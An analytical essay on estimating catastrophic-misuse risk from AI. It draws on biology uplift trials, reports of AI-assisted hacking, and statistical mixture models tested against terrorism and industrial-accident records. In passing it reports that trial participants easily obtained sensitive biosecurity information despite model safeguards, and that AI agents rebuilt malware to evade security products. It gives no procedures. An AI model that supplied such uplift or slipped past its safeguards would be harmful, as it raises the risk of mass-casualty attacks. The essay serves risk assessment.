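*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic trial so far. The researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

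There was a little more evidence of an effect on the individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly on growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

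A small gain on each task could produce a large gain overall. If a plan has three steps that must all work, and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance that the whole plan works by about 2.7. Hong and colleagues found no such gain in the number of people who finished, but only nine people finished in total, so they could easily have missed a real gain.

The effects are much larger in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full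 benefit. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The difference between the two trials fits what weapons scholars say about tacit knowledge. AI can supply an answer, but a beginner still has to notice that a cell culture looks wrong. The laboratory trial may understate what an attacker could do with AI, because it used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Its participants were also volunteers with a fixed schedule, whereas a fanatic might keep trying for years. But it may also overstate what a lone attacker could do, because the organisers provided a working laboratory, which the attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention.

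AI may help trained people more than novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a response to a catastrophic biological scenario from the attacker's side. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though graders judged even the best plan not fully workable. The trial was on paper, and published laboratory trials have so far concentrated on novices. If experts gain the most, AI would mainly strengthen state programmes and the rare trained scientist who wants to kill, and would do less to turn amateurs into a threat.

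Companies cannot fully control who receives this help. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites OpenAI's finding that this model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. The best models on that test came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

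Uplift also makes the other crossings more dangerous. The invented country's fraudsters added little risk partly because each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Suppose they turn to mass killing as often as the German suspects left for Syria, and AI raises each attempt's chance of success to 1 in 500. Their combined risk would be about 1 in 450 a year, slightly more than the hidden group posed before AI. AI would presumably make the hidden group more dangerous too, so the fraudsters might still pose less risk. But the number of fraudsters would now matter to the total, and their rate of crossing, which had looked negligible, would need a proper estimate.

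### Motive or skill as the dividing line

Anthropic concludes that sophistication in hacking "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators can no longer confidently tell a spy from a thief by technique alone. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it, which once took a team of specialists. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, working for money, copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anyone can now download tools that provide much of the same automation.

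Hong's novices still mostly failed, so in biology hands-on skill continues to separate people who could make a pathogen from those who could only describe how. Hacking cases and written tests are not enough reason to drop skill from the classification yet.

For estimating the tail, however, it is better to classify people by motive. AI can change a person's skill within months, and a change to one model affects the skill of many types of actor at once. A classification by capacity alone, such as James Zhang's, would have to move people between tiers with each new model, even if the number of people who want mass death stayed the same. If types are defined by motive, skill can vary within each type, and analysts could update their estimates of it from trials and the everyday record.

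How an actor regards deaths is the part of motive that matters, and labels such as "ideological" or "criminal" do not capture it. Those labels would separate Chkhikvishvili's group from much of 764, although some members of both enjoyed the idea of killing.

Sorting actors by motive is difficult because motive is hard to see. Van Rootselaar and the Texas teenager wrote similar things to the same chatbot, and experienced reviewers could not tell which of them would kill. Motive can also change, as it did for the prisoners who became jihadists, so an analyst who sorts actors this way has to estimate how often people move between types, and update the estimate when a war, a new movement or possibly a new chatbot changes the rate. Skill is easier to measure, but knowing it precisely would not have helped OpenAI's reviewers, because the attack in Tumbler Ridge required so little of it.

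## Mixture models of actor types, with a worked example

Once an analyst has sorted actors by motive, a mixture model puts them back together on one frequency-severity curve. It gives each actor type its own rate of incidents and its own spread of severities, then adds the types up:

N(x) = Σ λₖ Sₖ(x), summed over the types k

N(x) is the expected number of incidents a year above severity x. λₖ (lambda) is the number of incidents type k causes in an average year, and Sₖ(x) is the share of them above x. Each type's component of N(x) is λₖ Sₖ(x). A failed attack counts as a low-severity incident, so a type that usually fails has a small Sₖ(x) when x is high.

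Earthquake engineers add up rates in the same way. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explains that there are too few observations to measure the rate of the worst shaking at a site directly, so engineers estimate a rate for each nearby fault and add them. In one of his examples, a site lies 10 kilometres from fault A, which produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once a century on average, and 20 kilometres from fault B, which produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once in 500 years. Fault A causes about three-quarters of the shaking above 0.38 times the acceleration of gravity. Above about 1.5 times gravity, fault B contributes more, although it ruptures only a fifth as often.

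Small and large earthquakes on one fault may still come from the same mechanism, as the power-law view holds. The sum is needed because a town can lie near several faults. Hydrologists face a similar problem because snowmelt, rain and tropical storms all cause river floods. On the Lehigh River in Pennsylvania, splitting the flood record by cause generally gave higher estimates of flood size at a given probability.

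### Three invented types

A second invented country, larger than the first, logs about 10,010 incidents a year. Its severity scale starts at 1, the smallest harm anybody records, and an incident at 100 does a hundred times as much harm. Putting fraud and deaths on one scale requires deciding how much fraud is as harmful as a death, and the example assumes someone has done so.

Within each type, severity follows a power law, Sₖ(x) = x^(−a). A larger exponent a makes severe incidents rarer. With a = 3, each tenfold rise in severity makes an incident a thousand times rarer. With a = 0.5, it becomes only about three times rarer, close to the ratio that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for chemical and biological terrorism.

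| Actor type | Exponent a | Incidents a year above 1 (λ) | Above 100 | Above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Violent individuals | 1.5 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Mass-casualty groups | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| All types | | 10,010 | 0.022 | 0.00021 |

The opportunists represent everyday misusers. They cause 99.9 per cent of all incidents but only about one in 21,000 of those above a severity of 10,000. The groups cause one incident every 50 years but account for about 95 per cent of the rate above 10,000. Opportunists contribute most up to a severity of 100, violent individuals between 100 and 500, and the groups above that.

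A model can also have a continuous range of types instead of three. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025), which deals with such models, warns that weight at the upper end of the range can strongly affect the tail. In the invented country, the groups have this effect even though they account for only one incident in 500,000.

The groups do not cause most of the country's total harm, however. Opportunist incidents have an average severity of 1.5, so 10,000 of them add up to 15,000 a year. The groups have no finite average, because with an exponent below 1 the rare, enormous incidents outweigh all the others. An analyst has to impose a ceiling to calculate one. If no incident can exceed a million, the groups average about 2,000 per incident, or 40 a year. An official dividing up a fraud budget would be right to concentrate on the many small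 incidents. The rare, enormous ones matter to someone who thinks one loss of 10,000 is much worse than 10,000 losses of 1, for example because a country can recover from the small ones.

### One curve through all the records

Suppose the analyst knows nothing about types and fits a single power law to the whole log. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the exponent that makes the recorded severities most probable. For a power law starting at 1, that exponent is the number of incidents divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their severities. The average logarithm for a type is 1/a, so in a year with the expected mix of incidents the calculation is:

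10,010 ÷ (10,000/3 + 10/1.5 + 0.02/0.5) = 10,010 ÷ 3,340 ≈ 2.997

The fitted curve is almost identical to the curve for opportunists alone. It gives a rate of one incident above 10,000 every 97 million years. The true rate is one in about 4,800 years, so the single curve understates it about 20,000-fold.

The analyst could hardly tell from the log that the incidents come from a mixture. Over ten years, the fitted curve predicts 101 incidents above a severity of 10 and the true mixture predicts 103, while chance alone moves such a count by about ten in either direction. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023), a study of the time between conflicts, argues informally that mixtures are hard to spot because a mixture of power laws can come close to a single power law whose exponent is the weighted average of the separate ones. The weights are shares of incidents,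 so the opportunists, who cause most incidents, largely determine that average.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a power law often applies only above some minimum value, so the analyst could discard the small incidents and fit the rest. Fitting only incidents above 10 gives an exponent of 2.90 and an estimate still about 10,000 times too low. Fitting only those above 100 gives an exponent of 1.57 and an estimate about 13 times too low. But the country has an incident above 100 only once in 45 years, so the analyst would have too few incidents to fit.

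### Why opportunists' records leave the groups' rate unchanged

The analyst now has a better log, which correctly labels each incident with its type. They look for the rates and exponents that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the records.

Suppose that in T years the log records nₖ incidents of type k. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the likelihood of that type's records is:

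Lₖ = e^(−λₖT) × λₖ^(nₖ) × the product of aₖ x^(−aₖ−1) over its incidents

This leaves out factors that do not depend on the rate or the exponent. The first two terms cover how many incidents there were, and the product covers how severe they were. If the types also act independently of each other, the likelihood of the whole log is:

L = L₁ × L₂ × L₃

The groups' rate λ₃ and exponent a₃ appear only in L₃. Changing the opportunists' records changes L₁, which multiplies L by the same factor for every value of λ₃, so the value of λ₃ that maximizes L does not change. The best estimate of λ₃ is n₃/T, with the same uncertainty, whether the log contains ten thousand opportunist incidents or ten million. The separation argument's fourth premise rests on this result.

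A Bayesian analyst, who starts with beliefs about each rate and updates them on the evidence, gets the same result if the data have no gaps and the starting beliefs about the different parameters are independent. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), which covers models linking many uncertain quantities, gives these two conditions. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) includes a lemma that, under these conditions, parameters that were independent before the data arrived remain independent afterwards.

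Beliefs about the two rates would depend on each other if people often moved from fraud to mass killing, or if a shared factor, such as a model's capability, affected both rates. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the rate for mass-killing groups from those groups' own record.

That record changes very slowly. If the rate is 0.02, the chance of a year without a group incident is e^(−0.02), or 0.980. If the rate is 0.04, the chance is 0.961. An analyst who thought both rates equally likely at the start of the year would put the chance of the higher one at 49.5 per cent after a quiet year. In the same year, 10,000 opportunist incidents would let the analyst estimate the opportunists' rate to within about 2 per cent. But doubling the groups' rate nearly doubles the number of incidents above the 10,000 threshold, while doubling the opportunists' rate adds one part in 21,000.

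By the same reasoning as the 3/T rule, about 150 years without a group incident would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. One group incident would double the odds in favour of the higher rate, cancelling out about 35 such years.

The groups' exponent is just as hard to estimate. Suppose the only group incident on record has a severity of 100. With the same 2.5 per cent cut-offs we used for the rate of groups like Aum, the exponent could be anything from 0.006 to 0.80. The share of group incidents with a severity above 10,000 could then be as high as 95 per cent or as low as 1 in 1,600.

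### Incidents without labels

Real logs often lack reliable labels for actor type. Tumbler Ridge showed how hard it is to tell who means what they type, and many fraudsters and hackers are never identified. For an unlabelled incident of severity x, the analyst can calculate only the probability that it came from type k. This is the type's expected frequency at that severity, λₖ aₖ x^(−aₖ−1), divided by the sum of these frequencies over all types.

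| Severity of the incident | Opportunist | Violent individual | Mass-casualty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.86% | 0.14% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 13% | 87% |

Calculating these chances requires the rates and exponents, which the analyst is trying to find. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Arthur Dempster and two colleagues named in 1977, therefore starts from guesses at the rates and exponents. The expectation step uses them to divide each incident among the types, so an incident of severity 100 counts as 0.65 of an opportunist's, 0.33 of a violent individual's and 0.02 of a group's. The maximisation step calculates new rates and exponents from these fractions, with the same formulas as for labelled records. EM repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

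Each round makes the records at least as probable under the model as they were before, but the method can stop at a solution that is better than those near it and not the best overall. Analysts therefore usually try several starting points.

EM works well for types that are common and look different from each other, but the groups are rare and most of their incidents look like the opportunists'. In a typical year the country's worst incident has a severity of about 25. Four out of five group incidents would fall below that (25^(−0.5) is 0.2), where they would be indistinguishable from the opportunists'. If the analyst starts with a group rate of 0.02 and holds everything else at its true value, one round of EM on such a year gives 0.016. Starting at 0.04 gives 0.032.

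The method has divided the starting guess among 10,000 small incidents and added the shares back up. If the analyst stops early, the result is mostly the starting guess. The rate shrinks towards zero if the analyst continues, because the log can be explained without any groups. With the groups at zero, the estimated rate above 10,000 is about 21 times too low.

Missing labels also make a quiet year less informative. The analyst can rule out only group incidents severe enough to stand out, so the likelihood ratio between the two rates moves closer to 1, from 0.98 to about 0.996.

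### Identifiable in theory

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would reveal the true values. For mixtures, this means each mixture must correspond to only one set of components and weights, a definition that dates from the 1960s and is given in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020). The invented country's model meets this requirement because the logarithm of a power-law severity follows an exponential distribution, which belongs to a family that Cai and colleagues list as identifiable.

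With unlimited records, the analyst could first estimate the groups' rate and exponent from the far end of the curve, where only the groups matter. Subtracting the groups' component would then let the analyst estimate the violent individuals' component, and subtracting that would leave the opportunists'. But a real log lacks data in the tail, where this procedure has to start.

In principle, the bulk also contains evidence of the groups, because they add a few incidents at every severity. Between severities of 10 and 25, they add 0.0023 incidents a year to about 9.6 from the other types. Even if the analyst knew the other types' parameters exactly, that excess would take nearly two million years to grow as large as the random variation in the count.

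Similar problems occur in other mixture models. *Singularity structures and impacts on parameter estimation in finite mixtures of distributions* (2016) reports that estimates can converge extremely slowly near certain parameter values, even when the model is identifiable and the analyst knows how many components it has.

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, studied the simpler question of whether any test can detect that a rare component exists at all. It arises in astrophysics and in disease surveillance, where officials want to notice an outbreak while few people are infected. Cai and Wu score a test by adding its chance of a false alarm to its chance of a miss, so blind guessing scores 1 and a perfect test scores 0. If the share of rare records shrinks faster than one over the number of records as that number grows, every test's score approaches 1, however unusual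 the rare records look.

In the invented country, about 98 per cent of yearly logs contain no group incident. These logs look the same as they would if no groups existed, so no test on one year's log can score below 0.98. Violent individuals cause one incident in a thousand. Judging by Cai and Wu's bell-curve examples, a component that common can be detectable in a log of 10,010 incidents if its incidents stand out enough.

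### How many types to include

The analyst also has to decide how many types there are. A common way to estimate this from the data is to assign a starting probability to each possible number of components and update it as records accumulate. Cai and colleagues proved that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow, and the model keeps adding components. They illustrated this with gene-activity data from mouse brain cells and lung tissue. Setting an upper limit on the number of components does not solve the problem, because the estimate then typically settles at the limit.

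Fraud losses would never follow a power law exactly. If a mixture model with no fixed number of types were fitted to a million of them, it would probably divide the fraudsters into more and more types to improve the fit. The extra types would describe differences between scams, and none of them would need to resemble a group that wants mass death.

The choice matters much more at the top of the curve than elsewhere. The next table gives four models of the invented country. The last model adds a state programme that causes one incident per thousand years, with an exponent of 0.25.

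| Types in the model | Incidents a year above 10,000 | One in |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled type | 0.00000001 | 97 million years |
| Opportunists and violent individuals | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| The same, plus mass-casualty groups | 0.00021 | 4,800 years |
| The same, plus a state programme | 0.00031 | 3,200 years |

Ten years of unlabelled records would not reliably distinguish any two of these models, since they predict nearly the same number of incidents at every severity the log is likely to contain. An analyst has to justify including the groups or the state programme with evidence from outside the log, such as the history of Aum Shinrikyo or of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Seismologists likewise use both geological evidence and records of past earthquakes to find faults.

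The groups' rate is known only loosely, since Aum's single case is consistent with anything from 0.0007 to 0.16 a year. Applied to the invented country, that range would make the three-type model give between 0.000017 and 0.0016 incidents a year above 10,000, about a 95-fold difference.

Baker describes how engineers who cannot choose between models draw up a logic tree, in which each branch is a complete model weighted by how much they believe it, and average the rates across the branches. Equal weights on the four models above give about 0.00013 incidents a year above 10,000, or one every 7,500 years. Nearly all of that average comes from the last two models, so a sceptic who halved their combined weight would roughly halve the answer. Ten more years of fraud reports would not show whether the sceptic was right.

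### Mixtures built from expert estimates

Researchers have started to build AI risk models along these lines, relying on experts for much of the information missing from the records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out an approach that the research organisation SaferAI developed mainly on cyberattacks. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, taken from RAND's OC1 to OC5 categories, with a target and a method of attack. The lists allowed 560 combinations, which the team cut down by asking which had happened before and which were plausible. An amateur, for instance, will not usually attack a well-guarded defence target.

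For each scenario, the researchers first consider attackers without AI and estimate how many there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. To check the reviewing process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was assessing and gave false reasons for them. The expert objected to all three.

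Murray and colleagues considered using incident reports as evidence of how much AI helps attackers, but judged AI-specific reports too scarce for robust analysis. They also admit that their selection favours scenarios that have been common in the past. They defend this for a forecast of the next 12 months because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That is reasonable for ordinary losses, but in the invented country, leaving out the one incident in 500,000 that comes from the groups removes almost all of the tail.

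A second weakness of Murray and colleagues' method is that the experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average outcome but not the spread of outcomes around it. The researchers expect this to understate the total risk where severities have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are not rare enough to ignore, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

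The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine cyber scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. The increase did not vary in a uniform way between low-level and high-level attackers, so an analyst could not account for AI by multiplying every type's rate by the same number. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

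*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same methodology for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could calibrate the model for cyberattacks with public incident data, tests on simulated networks and a breakdown of the routes that different actors take, but it found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical floor.

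## What accident, terrorism and cyber-loss records show

Factory inspectors, terrorism researchers and insurers have recorded small and large harms for much longer than AI developers have. Their records provide a test of the separation argument's third premise, that the most severe outcomes come almost entirely from people attempting mass killing. They are also relevant to an older and broader idea, that small events predict large ones. If that idea held in every field, a company could learn about catastrophes by counting scams, even if very different people were behind the two.

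### Heinrich's triangle

The idea has been most influential in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, of the American insurer Travelers, published a ratio that safety managers still draw as a triangle. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He believed that all 330 accidents shared causes, mostly unsafe acts by workers, so preventing the small ones would also prevent the major one.

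A steady ratio of small to large accidents is not evidence that they have the same causes. Suppose workers in one factory slip on the same oily floor 330 times, and by chance 300 slips cause no injury, 29 cause bruises and one causes a broken hip. Cleaning the floor would prevent the bruises and the broken hip, as Heinrich expected. Another factory could have the same ratio from 300 harmless trips, 29 cut fingers and one fall from a roof, but preventing the cut fingers would not prevent the fall.

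In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) disputes what he calls two myths in safety practice: that unsafe acts cause most accidents, and that reducing the number of accidents reduces serious injuries in proportion. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports two of his earlier objections to Heinrich's ratio. Heinrich changed it in later editions of his book without explaining why, and his original files no longer exist, so nobody can check whether the 330 accidents had anything in common. Some editions gave the ratio only for accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, a much narrower claim than safety managers took from it.

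American injury statistics don't fit the broad version. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years, when a proportional fall would have cut it by about a fifth. Minor injuries may have fallen partly because employers reported fewer of them, but that would be another reason not to use minor injuries to predict deaths.

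### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped far too much flammable liquid into a distillation tower. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reported that the refinery's injury rate the previous year had been the lowest in its history.

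BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its American refineries. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling dangerous substances. Injury rates mostly count slips, cuts and strained backs. Gloves and handrails can reduce those injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing.

Smaller incidents did precede the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that operators had let the liquid in the tower rise too high during most start-ups. BP did not investigate these events. The overfilled towers were a reason to worry, even though the record of minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, made the refinery seem to be getting safer.

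*Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* (Taylor, May and colleagues, 2018) lists Texas City alongside the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Disasters in such different industries may well share management failings, such as a habit of living with known faults. Large accidents would share these causes with each other, and an injury rate does not measure them.

### Ratios within one kind of hazard

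The safety researcher Linda Bellamy used Dutch government records to examine what small and large accidents have in common. In a 2015 paper she concluded that frequent, less severe accidents can help explain the worst ones, but only if they involve the same type of hazard. For example, a fall from a ladder that breaks an arm is useful evidence about fatal falls from ladders, but it is little help in understanding gas leaks.

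Bellamy (2018) describes an unusually good database of every reportable accident that Dutch inspectors had investigated. It includes more than 30,000 occupational accidents from 1998 to 2014 and 330 accidents from 2004 to 2018 in which a plant lost containment of a dangerous substance. For each one, analysts traced the sequence of events and recorded which safety barriers failed, so they can compare the causes of mild and severe accidents as well as their numbers.

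But the database can't test all of Heinrich's triangle. Dutch employers only have to report accidents that kill someone, injure them permanently or put them in hospital, so the 300 accidents without injury and most of the 29 minor ones are missing. The only near misses Bellamy lists are 59 from a single company. Her result is about serious and fatal accidents. There are also few cases at the top of the triangle, since only about a tenth of the 330 losses of containment, roughly two a year, were bad enough to report to the European Union's database of major accidents.

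For AI misuse, the result suggests that small break-ins are evidence about large ones, and that failed attempts to grow a pathogen are evidence about successful attempts. It gives no reason to treat dating scams as evidence about attempts to grow pathogens.

### One curve for terrorist attacks

The strongest evidence against the separation argument comes from terrorism. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 attacks between 1968 and 2006 that killed at least one person. It found that the number of deaths per attack follows one power law from about 12 deaths upwards, with an exponent of 2.38, and concluded that "there is no fundamental difference between small and large events". That conclusion contradicts the common view that an attack like September 11 is an outlier, different in kind from a bombing that kills two.

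Their exponent of 2.38 describes how often an attack kills exactly a given number of people. The mixture model's exponents describe how often an incident exceeds a given severity, which makes them lower by one, so the comparable figure is 1.38. At that value, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer.

The pattern is hard to explain as an accident of one period or place. It lasted almost forty years, through the end of the Cold War and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. It also held for rich and poor countries and for each type of weapon, though with different exponents. Standard models of where terrorism happens could not reproduce it. When Clauset and colleagues adapted one to predict deaths, the largest attack it predicted killed fewer than ten people.

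Clauset and colleagues suggested that the pattern could come from a contest between plotters and the police. The longer plotters plan, the more people they could kill, but the less likely they are to carry out the attack. If the potential death toll doubles every month and 38 per cent of plots survive each month, each doubling of deaths makes an attack 2.6 times rarer, which gives a power law with the exponent they found. On this account, a massacre comes from an ordinary plot that the police failed to stop for an unusually long time.

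### How merging cells produce an exponent of 5/2

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, in which terrorist cells merge and break up. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, worked out a more general version. It has five assumptions:

1. There is a large, constant pool of N people inclined towards terrorism.
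2. They work alone or in cells of any size.
3. Any two cells can merge, with a probability proportional to the number of possible pairings between their members. A cell of three and a cell of four have twelve such pairings.
4. A cell sometimes falls apart completely, leaving its members on their own.
5. Every cell is equally likely to attack, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size.

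After a while the number of cells of each size settles down. Let m(k) be the number of people who belong to cells of size k. If N is large, mergers are so much more frequent than break-ups that the analysis can ignore break-ups for any particular size. New cells of size k must then form as fast as existing ones merge into something larger:

½ Σ m(i) m(j) = N m(k), summed over all i and j that add up to k

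The sum is halved because it counts each pair of sizes twice. In the model, half the pool works alone, so m(1) = N/2. Putting that into the equation for k = 2 gives m(2) = N/8, the equation for k = 3 gives m(3) = N/16, and so on. For large cells, m(k) shrinks in proportion to k^(−3/2). The number of cells is the number of people divided by k, so it shrinks in proportion to k^(−5/2). Deaths are proportional to cell size, so they follow a power law with an exponent of 5/2, close to the 2.4 researchers have estimated for attacks worldwide.

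With a pool of 10,000 people, the model gives 5,000 people on their own, 625 pairs, about 208 groups of three and about nine groups of ten. A group of exactly 100 exists only about 3 per cent of the time. The model has no separate type of person who becomes a mass killer. The members of a group of 100 were alone or in small cells earlier, and will be again when it breaks up. If terrorism worked like this, the number of small cells would be excellent evidence about the number of large ones.

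The result also does not depend on how cells break up. Clauset and Wiegel infer that police who concentrate on breaking up cells may not make attacks less severe in the long run unless the pool also shrinks.

It is unclear how much weight the model deserves, because many mechanisms produce power laws and Clauset and Wiegel say that researchers have not systematically tested its assumptions. They note that merging is conventionally thought to be dangerous for a secret organisation, although some jihadist cells have done it. The weakest assumption is probably that deaths are proportional to the size of the cell. Two men carried out the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, and one man with a lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016. AI that did the work of several plotters would further weaken the link between cell size and deaths.

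### Forecasting an attack the size of September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising September 11 was, given the record of smaller attacks. Their data covered 13,274 fatal attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. They removed from the data the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next largest.

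In a simple version of the calculation with an exponent of 2.4, an attack that kills at least ten people has a (2,749/10)^(−1.4) chance of killing 2,749 or more, or about 1 in 2,600. Among 994 such attacks in forty years, the expected number that large is 0.38, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 per cent.

Their full method resampled the record thousands of times and fitted a curve to each sample. With a power law, the estimated probability of an attack at least as large as September 11 was 30 or 35 per cent, depending on how they chose where the tail starts. Two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well and gave 19 and 11 per cent. All of these are too high for September 11 to count as a freak event. An analysis restricted to mostly international attacks before 1998 gave 48 per cent, so an analyst could have concluded from much smaller attacks, three years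 beforehand, that one of this size was possible.

They then forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021, for three assumptions about how common terrorism would be.

| Fatal attacks a year | Chance of at least one attack the size of September 11 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4 to 12% |
| 2,000 | 19 to 46% |
| 10,000 | 64 to 94% |

The chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of ordinary attacks, a link that does not exist between scams and mass killing under the separation argument. During the forecast decade, no attack killed as many people as September 11, unless one counts the Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis of Sinjar in August 2014 as a single attack. A household survey put the deaths there at about 3,100, nearly half of them executions. The forecast chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 was 19 to 46 per cent, so the decade barely tests the forecast, whichever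 way Sinjar is counted.

### Splitting the attacks by weapon and place

Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate curve to each type of weapon. The table gives their estimates for 1968 to 2007, the number of attacks, and the exponents that Clauset and colleagues had found for deaths and injuries combined.

| Weapon | Attacks causing casualties, 1968–2006 | Exponent | Chance of an attack killing 2,749 or more, 1968–2007 |
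|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.5 | 37% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 2.2 | 6% |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 | 1% |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 | 2% |

Arson was about 35 times rarer than shooting but contributed slightly more to the chance of a catastrophe. The chance of an attack of this size with any weapon was 56 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when a single curve covered all the attacks. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but a mixture would produce a difference in this direction.

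The split matters even more for attacks larger than any on record. Extending the pooled curve for deaths and injuries gives an attack with 100,000 casualties about once in 6,800 years. The curve for chemical and biological weapons alone, based on 19 of nearly 11,000 attacks, gives one in about 640 years, roughly ten times the rate. That second estimate is very shaky, because the uncertainty in its exponent allows anything from one in 64 years to one in 6,400, and because it depends heavily on a casualty figure for Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo that Clauset and colleagues consider too high. But it shows that an analyst can go wrong by extending a curve fitted mainly to guns and bombs, just as BP went wrong by tracking sprains.

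Clauset and Woodard separately analysed attacks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but did not break their results down by region of the world. OECD attacks made up 5 per cent of fatal attacks. A curve fitted to all the fatal OECD attacks gave a 3 per cent chance of an attack the size of September 11, while a curve fitted only to those that killed ten or more people gave 23 per cent. In these data, small attacks were a poor guide to large ones, even within terrorism.

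Clauset and Wiegel report that the power law does not hold when the data are split by region, such as Europe or North America, or by tactic, such as assassination or suicide bombing. This fits better with the smooth worldwide curve coming from adding up different places and methods than with a single mechanism at work everywhere.

### Can a mixture produce the same curve?

A mixture can have a power-law tail even when none of its parts does, and physicists have known of examples for some time. Chakraborti's *A variational principle for the Pareto power law* shows this for a mechanical system made of unlike parts. *Econophysics studies in Estonia* (2010) describes the same effect in models of wealth. Each person's wealth has a thin tail, meaning that enormous fortunes are extremely unlikely, but people differ, and their distributions combine into a power law.

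The same thing can happen with invented terrorist groups. Suppose each group has its own average death toll, m, and the chance that one of its attacks kills more than x people is e^(−x/m). A group that averages ten deaths would then have no realistic chance of killing 2,749. Now let the groups differ, so that across all attacks 1/m follows a gamma distribution (a standard family of skewed curves) with a shape of 1.4 and a rate of 10. Adding up every group's attacks gives:

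S(x) = (10 / (10 + x))^1.4

In this model, death tolls well above ten follow a power law with almost the same exponent as real terrorism. Groups that average fewer than 100 deaths per attack carry out 97 per cent of all attacks, but almost none of those that kill more than 2,749 people. About 88 per cent of attacks above that size come from groups that average more than 1,000 deaths, which carry out only about one in 800 of all attacks. The curve is smooth even though the people responsible for the worst attacks are almost entirely different from those responsible for the rest.

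The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states the general problem: "we observe data, not generating processes". Its example is the reverse case, in which a single unchanging power law can look like a process whose volatility keeps changing. Whether a curve is smooth or irregular doesn't prove how many populations produced it.

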